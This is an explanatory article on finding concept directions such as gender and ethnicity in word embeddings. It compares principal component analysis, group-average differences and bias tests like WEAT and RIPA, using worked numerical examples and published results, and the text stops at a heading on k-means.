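# Finding concept directions in word embeddings: principal components, group averages and classifiers, and why they disagree

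## Word vectors, seed words and concept directions

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of typically 50 to 300 numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Some differences in meaning also seem to have a direction. The step from "he" to "she" is roughly parallel to the step from "father" to "mother", so we can define a gender direction and measure where "nurse" or "engineer" falls along it. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, looked for such directions for nationality, religion and occupation as well as gender. There are several methods for finding these directions, and they disagree. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, built a visualisation tool that offers four methods and reported "surprising differences"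 between them.

### From text to vectors

Word2vec, which researchers at Google published in 2013, learns by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. Continuous bag-of-words guesses a word from its neighbours. Skip-gram takes a word and guesses the neighbours, up to ten on either side in their experiments. It keeps two vectors per word, v for the word as the current one and u for the same word as a neighbour, and combines them with a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. For (4, 3) and (2, 1) that is 4×2 + 3×1 = 11. The probability that word o turns up near word w is then

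p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σ_c exp(u_c · v_w)

where the sum runs over every word c in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers until words that do occur together get a high probability. The sum is expensive for a large vocabulary, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, offered a cheaper task, negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. "School" and "university" keep similar company, and training therefore pushes their vectors together, an example from *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013).

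Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began instead with a table of counts of how often each word occurs near each other word. Their reasoning helps to explain why a difference between two vectors should mean anything. Take "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion tokens (roughly, words), "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. What the two words share cancels out of the ratio. Pennington and colleagues wanted a subtraction of vectors to recover it:

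(w_ice − w_steam) · c_k = log( P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) )

Here c_k is the vector of the context word k. The left-hand side should be about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and nearly zero for "fashion". The final model adds a constant for each word and fits the logarithms of the counts by least squares, giving less weight to rare pairs.

Word2vec and GloVe use different procedures, but both learn only from how often pairs of words occur together, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) points out. Their vectors amount to a compressed version of the table of these co-occurrence counts.

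### What analogies suggested

The idea of representing a relation between concepts as a step in space is older than word2vec and GloVe. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) traces it to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who in 1973 placed concepts in a space of a few dimensions and solved puzzles such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by completing a parallelogram. Word2vec revived the idea with vectors in which king − man + woman lies close to queen, and Madrid − Spain + France lies close to Paris. To test how general this was, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical analogies and counted only the exact word as correct. In one comparison, skip-gram solved 55% of the semantic analogies and 59% of the grammatical ones. GloVe later reached 75% overall.

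Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation. They treat a word as a bundle of two-valued attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and assume that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. How far two words occur together more often than chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and vectors built from that sum have the form

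w = c + α_1 u_1 + α_2 u_2 + … + α_d u_d

where α_k is +1 or −1 according to the word's value on attribute k, and the vectors c and u_k are the same for every word. Switching any word from masculine to feminine adds 2u_gender, whatever else the word means, so queen − king equals woman − man exactly. In this idealised world gender has one direction and nobody could disagree about it. The regularity also survives a good deal of damage to the model: random noise, the loss of most of the vocabulary, even the deletion of the co-occurrences that make up the analogy itself.

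Analogy scores make real word vectors look more regular than they are. The standard procedure excludes the three words in the question as possible answers, and *Sentence Analogies* (2020) reports that this rule raises scores drastically and may bias the results. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) adds that a correct answer may reflect a consistent step between pairs, or only that the answer was already close to a word in the question. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" returns "apples". The same man–woman step found the right plural for 76% of the singular–plural pairs tested, even though plurals have nothing to do with gender.

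Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, took the well-known analogy in their title as a sign of sexism in vectors trained on Google News. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reply that the way researchers ran such analogies distorted the results. Under the usual rule, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot be "doctor", even if "doctor" is the closest word. They accept that the vectors contain human biases but doubt that analogies are the way to find them. The direction itself therefore still has to be measured.

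### The geometry in two numbers

Two-number vectors are enough to show the operations. Suppose "she" is (4, 3), "he" is (1, −1), "nurse" is (2, 1) and "engineer" is (2, −1).

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so "she" has length 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 11 / (5 × 2.24) = 0.98 with "she" and 0.32 with "he".

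Subtracting "he" from "she" gives the difference vector (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which can serve as a concept direction. The projection of a word vector x onto v is the dot product v·x, which gives the word's position along that direction. The projection is 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2.0 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "engineer", so "nurse" lies further towards the "she" end. The multiples of v, such as (3, 4) and (−6, −8), form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. Combinations of two non-parallel directions fill a plane. In a 300-number embedding, a concept subspace could have one dimension or several.

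Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The first coordinates of "she" and "he" are 4 and 1, each 1.5 from their mean, so their variance is 2.25. The second coordinates, 3 and −1, have a variance of 4. Covariance measures whether two coordinates vary together. It is the average, over the words, of the product of each word's two deviations from the mean. Here the products are 1.5 × 2 and (−1.5) × (−2), which are both 3, so the covariance is 3. It is positive because the coordinates rise together. The covariance matrix contains these variances and covariances, and we can use it to calculate the variance along any direction. The variance is 6.25 along v, and it is zero at right angles to v because "she" and "he" differ only along v.

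To take a concept out of a vector, researchers subtract the vector's component along the concept direction:

x' = x − (v·x)v

For "nurse" this is (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. Rathore and colleagues call the operation linear projection, though "removal by projection" is a plainer name. It moves both "she" and "he" to (1.12, −0.84), so their vectors become identical, because this pair alone defined v. When the direction is computed from many pairs, the two words in a given pair usually still differ after the removal.

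### Seed words

Seed words are the words a researcher chooses to define the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues used matched pairs such as she–he and mother–father, whose definitions differ mainly in gender. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels what the two words share, such as parenthood for mother and father. Using several pairs should average out differences peculiar to any one pair.

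Other seed words come in unpaired groups. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan compared eight men's names with eight women's names in one test. "Mary" is no more the counterpart of "John" than of "Peter", so one can only compare the groups as wholes. Names also carry information about age and ethnicity, which the researchers used in other tests. The corpus limits the choice of names, and they had to drop some African American names that were too rare in it.

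Nationalities and occupations have no natural opposites to pair them with. Pairing "French" with "German" gives a direction that separates those two words, and pairing it with "Italian", an equally reasonable choice, gives a different direction. The analogy test does contain pairs such as Switzerland–Swiss, but the difference there is between a country and its adjective. For occupations, Rathore and colleagues used a single list, with "engineer", "scientist" and "lawyer" alongside "nurse", "maid" and "receptionist". There is no second group to subtract unless someone decides what to contrast occupations with.

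The same seed words can define different concepts, depending on how they are grouped. Rathore and colleagues obtained a direction for royalty by putting "king" and "queen" in one group and "man" and "woman" in the other. Grouping "king" with "man" and "queen" with "woman" defines gender instead.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Many evaluations of these directions use the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues modelled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, say men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, say career and family words. The association of one word w is its average cosine similarity to the words of A minus its average cosine similarity to the words of B:

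s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

The effect size d is the average association in X minus the average in Y, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) across both sets together:

d = ( mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B) ) / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

With the toy vectors, and with "she" and "he" as the attributes, "nurse" scores 0.98 − 0.32, or about 0.67, and "engineer" scores about −0.50. A d of zero means no difference between X and Y. To test significance, Caliskan and colleagues calculate how often a random split of the target words into two equal sets would produce a larger gap. In 300-number GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, men's names were associated more with career and women's names more with family, with d = 1.81. Comparing flowers with insects on pleasantness gave d = 1.50, while human subjects had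 given 1.35. Caliskan and colleagues warn against interpreting the two effect sizes in the same way, since the "subjects" of WEAT are words.

Because the denominator includes the gap between X and Y, d cannot exceed 2 when the sets are of equal size, and halving every association leaves it unchanged. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so an edit that shrinks a bias without reordering the words may barely change it. When all vectors are scaled to length one, s(w, A, B) is a kind of projection, equal to the dot product of w with the average of A minus the average of B. WEAT is therefore not quite a neutral way to compare methods, since one of them uses the same kind of difference of averages. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

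### What depends on the choice

Researchers use concept directions to measure how words relate to a concept. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto she − he, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. Simple counting would have misled them, because writers seldom state what readers already assume, and "male nurse" is therefore several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". Researchers can also use a direction to describe how a model represents gender or nationality. Korchinski and colleagues regard the linear structure of word vectors as the precursor of similar structure in large language models, so the question is still relevant beyond the early word-embedding programs.

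Choosing the right direction matters more when it is used to edit the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students in which two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the vectors cause John's page to rank higher. Removing a gender direction should prevent this if it is the right one. If the concept lay along a single direction and the edit removed another at 30 degrees to it, half of the concept's length would remain (the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5), and the edit would also remove something other than the concept.

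The right direction for a concept depends on what we take a concept to be. It may be the main axis along which the concept's seed words vary, which principal component analysis finds. It may be the difference between the average vectors of two groups of words, or the perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the groups, which a classifier learns from examples. Or the concept may take up several dimensions, in which case no single direction is right.

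## The view that a concept is the main axis of variation: principal component analysis

Gender is the most obvious difference among the words "man", "woman", "brother", "sister", "he" and "she". If their vectors reflect this, they should vary most along the gender direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction of greatest variation. It also gives the share of the total variation that lies along that direction, which serves as a check on the result. If one direction is not enough, PCA gives a second and a third, in decreasing order of variation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, point out that PCA needs no assumptions about the distribution of the data when used as a descriptive tool.

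### Components and eigenvalues

Start with the covariance matrix S of the vectors. For any unit vector a, the variance of the data along a is aᵀSa, where aᵀ is a written as a row. PCA looks for the a that makes this number as large as possible. Calculus shows that the answer must satisfy

S a = λ a

The vectors that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of S. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction, but multiplying an eigenvector by S changes only its length, by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. Since a has length one, aᵀSa = λaᵀa = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

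The toy vectors "she" = (4, 3) and "he" = (1, −1) had variances of 2.25 and 4 and a covariance of 3. Multiplying that covariance matrix by (0.6, 0.8) gives

(2.25×0.6 + 3×0.8, 3×0.6 + 4×0.8) = (3.75, 5) = 6.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6.25. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has eigenvalue zero. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives its share of the variance, which for the first component is 100% here.

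The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −a satisfies the equation whenever a does, so a researcher must then decide which end is female. The shares of variance also need careful interpretation when there are few words. Ten vectors in 300 dimensions have at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, so even pure noise would give the first component at least a tenth of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima cite work in which components computed from far fewer observations than variables bore little resemblance to the true ones.

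### Pooling the words or pairing them

Pooled PCA applies this procedure to all the seed-word vectors together, without labels. Rathore and colleagues compare four methods, and this is the only one that works on a single ungrouped list, so it is the natural choice for a concept such as occupation. But it relies on the strong assumption that the seed words vary more in the concept than in anything else.

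The seed words may well vary more in topic, or in how common they are, than in the concept. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) examined the principal components of whole vocabularies and found that a word's position on the top two reflects its frequency to a significant degree. The effect may be small for a short list of seed words that are all common, but nothing in pooled PCA prevents it. Suppose that the first coordinate of a two-number embedding reflects frequency and the second reflects gender, with "she" at (6, 1), "he" at (6, −1), "niece" at (0, 1) and "nephew" at (0, −1). The variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so pooled PCA returns (1, 0), which separates common words from rare ones and has nothing to do with gender.

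The usual fix is to pair the words. The differences she − he and niece − nephew are both (0, 2), so frequency cancels and only gender remains. Paired PCA takes the first component of such difference vectors. It relies on the milder assumptions that the two words in each pair differ mainly in the concept and that the differences share a direction.

Pairing also helps when a word's own position is misleading. In the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that both "female" and "male" lie on the female side of their gender direction, with "female" further out. They speculated that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. Because "female" is further out, the difference from "male" to "female" still points toward the female side.

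Frequency cancels only if the two words are about equally common. In *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), changing the frequency of "boy" changed the direction of the difference between "boy" and "girl". This may not matter much for gender, since words like "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most corpora, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst observe in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019). They add that one cannot assume this balance for vaguer contrasts, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

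### The ten gender pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who proposed paired PCA for word vectors, used ten pairs because a single pair is unreliable. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people of either gender. They give three reasons why the difference vectors of real pairs are not exactly parallel. First, different pairs have different biases. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other pairs. Words also have several senses, as when a regulator "grandfathers" an old arrangement. Finally, the word counts in any finite corpus contain random error.

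To see whether the pairs matched what people mean by gender, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words with a stereotypical gender, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often. A pair such as she–he classified a word as female if the word's vector was closer to "she" than to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues report these accuracies:

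| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50%, so every pair contains a good deal of information about gender. The pairs are not interchangeable, though, since Mary–John does worst on definitions but better than most on stereotypes. Female–male, which might seem the purest pair, does worst on stereotypes. The exercise tested the pairs individually, not the component that Bolukbasi and colleagues later computed from them.

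They scaled the ten difference vectors to length one and ran PCA. The first component explained most of the variance and far more than any other. For comparison, they ran PCA on ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaging the results over 1,000 draws. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so no component can explain much more than a tenth of the variance, and the shares decreased gradually from first to last. This contrast is good evidence that the ten differences share a direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents only gender, because it would also include anything else that distinguishes the ten female words from their male partners.

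With the first component g in hand, they measured how gendered a set N of supposedly neutral words is:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w∈N} |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts as full bias. At c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine similarity with g. For 327 occupations, that score was 0.08. An open-source reimplementation, Responsibly, gives 0.073 for the Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 0.08 as confirming that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction.

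That reading seems generous, because two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(300π)), or 0.046, and the occupations' average of 0.08 is less than twice that. This baseline is rough, since real word vectors are not random, and an average over 327 words can hide some strongly gendered ones. Still, the lists of extreme occupations are much stronger evidence of the bias than this score.

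### Which mean to subtract

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe their method in two ways. In one passage they take the principal components of the difference vectors. In their formal algorithm they subtract from each word the mean of its own pair, the midpoint, and analyse the resulting vectors, two for each pair. A comment in Responsibly's code notes that the original program works with midpoints and calls the other description a mistake. In fact the two procedures give the same direction. If d = x − y is the difference between the words of a pair, then

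x − (x + y)/2 = d/2 and y − (x + y)/2 = −d/2

PCA uses these vectors only through the products of their coordinates, where the two minus signs cancel. For a difference d, these products form the matrix ddᵀ. Each half contributes ddᵀ/4, so each pair contributes ddᵀ/2, and the matrix over all the pairs is exactly half the one for the differences. This halves every eigenvalue but leaves the eigenvectors and the shares of variance unchanged. Compusense's *Investigating control-centred results after uncentred principal component analysis* (2025) reports the same equivalence in sensory evaluation, where researchers compare test products with a control. Because the signs cancel, she − he and he − she also give the same result. The midpoint version has the advantage of extending to sets of three or more words, which have a mean but no single difference.

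All this assumes that the mean of the differences is not subtracted. Centring has no effect in the midpoint version, because the halves d/2 and −d/2 already average to zero, but with plain differences it can change the answer completely. Suppose that three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which agree on the first coordinate and disagree slightly on the second. Without centring, the sums of squares are 27 and 2, and the sum of the cross-products is 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. The first component is therefore the shared axis, (1, 0), which accounts for 27/29, or 93%, of the total sum of squares.

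Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), changes the differences to (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). This removes what the pairs had in common, so the first component is now (0, 1), the axis on which they differ. That component accounts for 100% of the remaining variance, so the usual check would make the wrong answer look better than the right one. Rathore and colleagues remark that difference vectors do not need centring, but one could go further and call centring them an error.

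This error is easy to make. According to Diffprivlib's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*, the PCA routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, centres its input automatically, but the TruncatedSVD routine does not.

Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, work out how much the mean matters. For n vectors with mean m, the uncentred matrix of squares and products equals the centred one plus n·mmᵀ. The mean therefore adds n‖m‖² along its own direction, and a long enough mean will determine the first component. The cosine similarity between the two is at least c, in absolute value, whenever

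n‖m‖² ≥ (σ²_max − σ²_min) / (1 − c²)

where σ²_max and σ²_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the centred matrix. In the example n‖m‖² is 27 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, which guarantees a cosine of at least 0.96. The actual value is 1. Centring leaves the first component unchanged if the mean happens to lie along the axis on which the vectors vary most around it, but there is no general reason why it should.

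Kim and You also discuss the statistical folklore that someone who has forgotten to centre the data can discard the first component, which mostly reflects the mean, and use the rest. Their results support this as an approximation when the mean is large. Discarding the mean is sensible for ordinary data, where it is a nuisance. But the mean of a set of difference vectors is the difference that the pairs have in common, so discarding the first component here would remove the concept.

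*Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (Kirtane and Anand, 2022) may contain an example of this. Kirtane and Anand computed one gender direction from difference vectors and another from midpoints, using the same pairs. They removed each direction from the embedding and scored the result with a test that correlates two rankings of words, one by similarity to the average masculine seed word and the other by similarity to the average feminine one. A higher score means less bias. Hindi words for anger scored 57.2% in the original embedding, 94.5% without the midpoint direction and 38.1% without the difference direction. On a second measure, where lower is better, removing the difference direction gave the better result, 0.4 against 1.1. The two directions should have been identical. Automatic centring of the differences would explain why they were not, but this is an inference,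 as Kirtane and Anand do not discuss it.

### A defence from how the vectors are learned

Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that removing g from neutral words led to fewer stereotyped analogies. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the edited vectors are also the ones an unbiased text would have produced, which the earlier work had not shown.

Their argument starts from M, the table of co-occurrence statistics that skip-gram with negative sampling and GloVe both compress. The entry M_{w,x} measures how strongly the words w and x go together, and the model approximates it by w · x_c, where x_c is the context vector of x. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word w as unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}. "Door" is unbiased with respect to male–female if it goes equally well with both. Suppose now that the model reproduces M exactly and that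 every context vector is λ times the corresponding word vector. Then

M_{w,x} − M_{w,y} = w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y)

Removing w's component along x − y makes the right-hand side zero, so the left-hand side is zero too. The edited vector is the one training would have produced on a corpus in which w was no more associated with x than with y. With several pairs, we remove w's component in the span of all their difference vectors.

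Real embeddings only partly meet the conditions. A few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce M exactly. In their proof, word and context vectors are proportional because the reconstruction is exact and the analogy holds exactly across the pairs. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, but Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled them to length one. The guarantee also covers only the pairs that define the subspace, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" or "policewoman".

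The theorem is a strong argument for removal by projection, but it supports removing the first component only indirectly, because it requires removing the whole span of the differences. Ten differences that are not parallel can span ten dimensions, and the first component is a single direction among them. If the analogy held exactly, all the differences would be the same vector and their span would be a line, but then any one pair would give the direction and PCA would be unnecessary.

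For measurement, Ethayarajh and colleagues do use the first component. Their relational inner product association, or RIPA, is the dot product w · b, where b is the first component of the difference vectors. They prefer a single direction here because the sign of the result then has a meaning, such as male or female. When one pair defines b and the model reproduces M exactly, RIPA for skip-gram comes to

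w · b = K log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

where K depends on x and y but not on w. This is the kind of ratio from which GloVe began: how much more likely "nurse" is to appear near "woman" than near "man".

They offer RIPA as a replacement for WEAT and object to WEAT's use of the cosine. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so even if w · x equals w · y, dividing by the lengths of x and y produces an apparent bias unless the two words are equally frequent. WEAT also depends heavily on the attribute words. "Door" is rated more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size is at its maximum of 2 both times, though the example is extreme because with one word in each set the effect size can only be 2 or −2. RIPA is less sensitive to the choice of pair provided that the pairs have nearly the same difference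 vector, but the three reasons Bolukbasi and colleagues give should make one doubt that they do.

RIPA has a counterpart in the corpus, so comparing the two separates the bias of the text from what training adds. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging the scores from the same ten gender pairs. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association barely changed, from 0.125 in the corpus to 0.119 in the vectors. It rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words, and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words with a legitimate gender, such as "queen". The score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. They explain that training pulls words together when they share many neighbours, even if they seldom occur side by side.

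They also used PCA to distinguish legitimate gender associations from stereotypes. They derived one component from pairs like man–woman and another from pairs like doctor–midwife, and edited a word only if its association with the second was stronger than its association with the first. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. Using Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of exempt words preserved 16.5% and 80.0%, respectively. The two sets of pairs must have given usefully different directions, even though a casual observer might describe both as gender.

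### Gender and occupation in language models

A language model gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "she" has no single vector to use in a subtraction. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied four fairly small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They used nine of the ten original pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they wanted to test the direction on names. To get one vector per word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, made a second copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, and averaged the word's vectors over the 6,000 contexts. Then they centred each pair on its midpoint and ran PCA.

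The first component accounted for between 32% and 42% of the variance in the four models. If the nine differences were unrelated, it would account for little more than 11%. When An and colleagues tried random pairs of words in Llama, the shares declined gradually from one component to the next. Random word pairs are a stricter comparison than random vectors because they include any structure that all words share. But the first component is less dominant than in the Google News vectors. Responsibly's code rejects a direction that explains less than half of the variance, so it would have rejected the first component in all four models.

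A better test is whether the direction carries the information about gender that the full vectors contain. An and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the usual gender of 470 American first names, using either a name's whole vector or only its projection onto the first component. These are the accuracies for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier:

| Model | Whole vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
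|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

In three of the four models, a single number did about as well as the whole vector or better, probably better because 329 training names are too few to fit a classifier with thousands of inputs. In the fourth, Mistral, some information was lost. An and colleagues also tried the average of the first two components, which did worse than the first alone, but the components' signs are arbitrary, so their average is not a well-defined direction. The first component's results are the best evidence so far that the first component of gendered pairs captures gender in words outside the seed list. They are not evidence that PCA finds the direction better than a difference of averages or the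 perpendicular to a classifier's boundary, because An and colleagues did not try those methods.

They then used the direction to study how context changes a name's vector. In a prompt that gives a person's name and occupation and asks for their gender, the name's vector moved towards the female end after a mostly female occupation and towards the male end after a mostly male one. This happened in all four models, and the vectors of ambiguous names generally moved more than those of strongly gendered names.

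Finally, An and colleagues asked the models to guess occupations from short biographies, inserting different first names into the same text. Llama identified dietitians more reliably when they had feminine names and pastors when they had masculine ones. For each of 28 occupations, they compared the strength of this bias with how closely the probability of the correct occupation followed the name's position on the gender direction. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The measure based on the gender direction missed some biases in the models' predictions, including those for "nurse" and "journalist", and indicated biases for "physician" and "accountant" that the predictions didn't show.

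## The view that a concept is the gap between two group averages

Another way to find a gender direction is to average the vectors of some female words, average the vectors of some male words, and subtract. For female words f_1, …, f_n and male words m_1, …, m_k, the mean-difference direction is

v = (f̄ − m̄) / ‖f̄ − m̄‖, where f̄ = (1/n) Σ f_i and m̄ = (1/k) Σ m_j

Rathore and colleagues point out that the two groups of words don't have to be paired or equal in size. The method also has no parameters to tune, and the resulting direction runs from one group's average to the other's, so researchers don't have to decide afterwards which end is female.

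Here is an example with three words a side:

| Female word | Vector | Male word | Vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (4, 3) | he | (1, −1) | (3, 4) |
| woman | (1, 5) | man | (−1, 0) | (2, 5) |
| sister | (7, 4) | brother | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (4, 4) | | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |

The gap between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Woman–man alone gives a direction 15 degrees to one side of v, and sister–brother alone gives one 16 degrees to the other side. Averaging reduces the effect of these differences between pairs. If each word's vector contains its own independent error, averaging ten words divides the variance of the error by ten.

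Other attributes can cancel too. In the idealised model of Korchinski and colleagues, where each attribute k adds +u_k or −u_k to a word's vector, the gap is

f̄ − m̄ = 2u_gender + Σ_k (a_k − b_k) u_k

The sum runs over the attributes other than gender, where a_k is the average value of attribute k among the female words and b_k is its average among the male words. Both averages lie between −1 and +1. An attribute drops out of the sum when it is equally common in both groups. The groups can therefore differ in size, but they should have the same mix of these attributes.

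### Matched pairs

When the words do come in pairs, it makes no difference whether we average first or subtract first:

(1/n) Σ (f_i − m_i) = f̄ − m̄

The mean difference is therefore the average of the difference vectors. Some sociologists build cultural dimensions such as class in the same way. Paired PCA starts from the same difference vectors, so the two methods can give different directions only if the vectors vary from pair to pair. In the table they vary a little, and their first component is (0.59, 0.80), half a degree from v.

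The same six words could instead be matched as she–man, woman–brother and sister–he. The differences become (5, 3), (−2, 4) and (6, 5). Their average is still (3, 4), but the first component is now (0.77, 0.63), 14 degrees from v. The poor matching adds differences unrelated to gender, such as the one between a pronoun and a kinship term, to the vectors that PCA analyses. Unlike "she", which clearly pairs with "he", a name such as "Mary" has no right match.

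### Names for gender, ethnicity and age

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, met this problem when they tried to use first names as seed words. They had trained GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and computed a gender direction from ordinary pairs, and many of the words furthest along it were names. They then took the ten most common names for each gender, such as Mary and John, leaving out ambiguous ones like Hope. They first paired the names at random and looked for the main component of the differences. One component stood out, much as it did for true pairs, but they judged the pairing "quite imprecise" because the names are not opposites, so they switched to the difference between the two groups' averages.

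The direction from names had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the one from gendered pairs. Removing the name-based direction from every vector reduced the WEAT score for career and family words from 1.62 to 1.22. Removing the pair-based direction reduced it about as much, to 1.23.

Names are more useful for ethnicity and age, which have few natural pairs. Dev and Phillips compared twelve European American names with twelve African American names and with twelve Hispanic ones. The words "latino" and "hispanic" lay close to the Hispanic end of the resulting direction, which suggests that it captured the intended contrast. The words "drugs" and "illegal" also lay close to that end, which is the kind of bias they wanted to remove. For age, they compared ten names common in the early 1900s with ten from the end of the century and after.

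To test the removal, they computed each direction from half of the names and ran WEAT on the other half, with positive and negative words as the attributes. These are the averages over three such splits:

| Contrast | WEAT before removal | WEAT after removal |
|---|---|---|
| European American and African American names | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European American and Hispanic names | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Younger and older names | 0.915 | 0.704 |

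The test names were not in the seed list, so the two large reductions show that the gap between six names and six others carries over to new names. But WEAT is an easy test for this method because it also relies on differences of averages. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) writes WEAT's numerator as a dot product with the gap between the two groups of names. An edit that closes this gap must therefore lower the score, even if other traces of ethnicity remain in the vectors. Dev and Phillips also did not try paired PCA or a classifier on these names, so the table doesn't show that the mean difference is the best method.

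The reduction for age is much smaller. One reason may be that the names are weaker markers of age, since the older list includes Amy and the younger list includes Arthur.

Each ethnic list has eight men's names and four women's, so gender cancels when we compare the full lists. If one list had four men's names and eight women's, the gap would contain (2/3)u_gender as well as 2u_ethnicity, and removing it would also remove some gender. But Dev and Phillips chose the halves arbitrarily, so the directions they tested may not have been balanced by gender.

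### "2-means" and k-means

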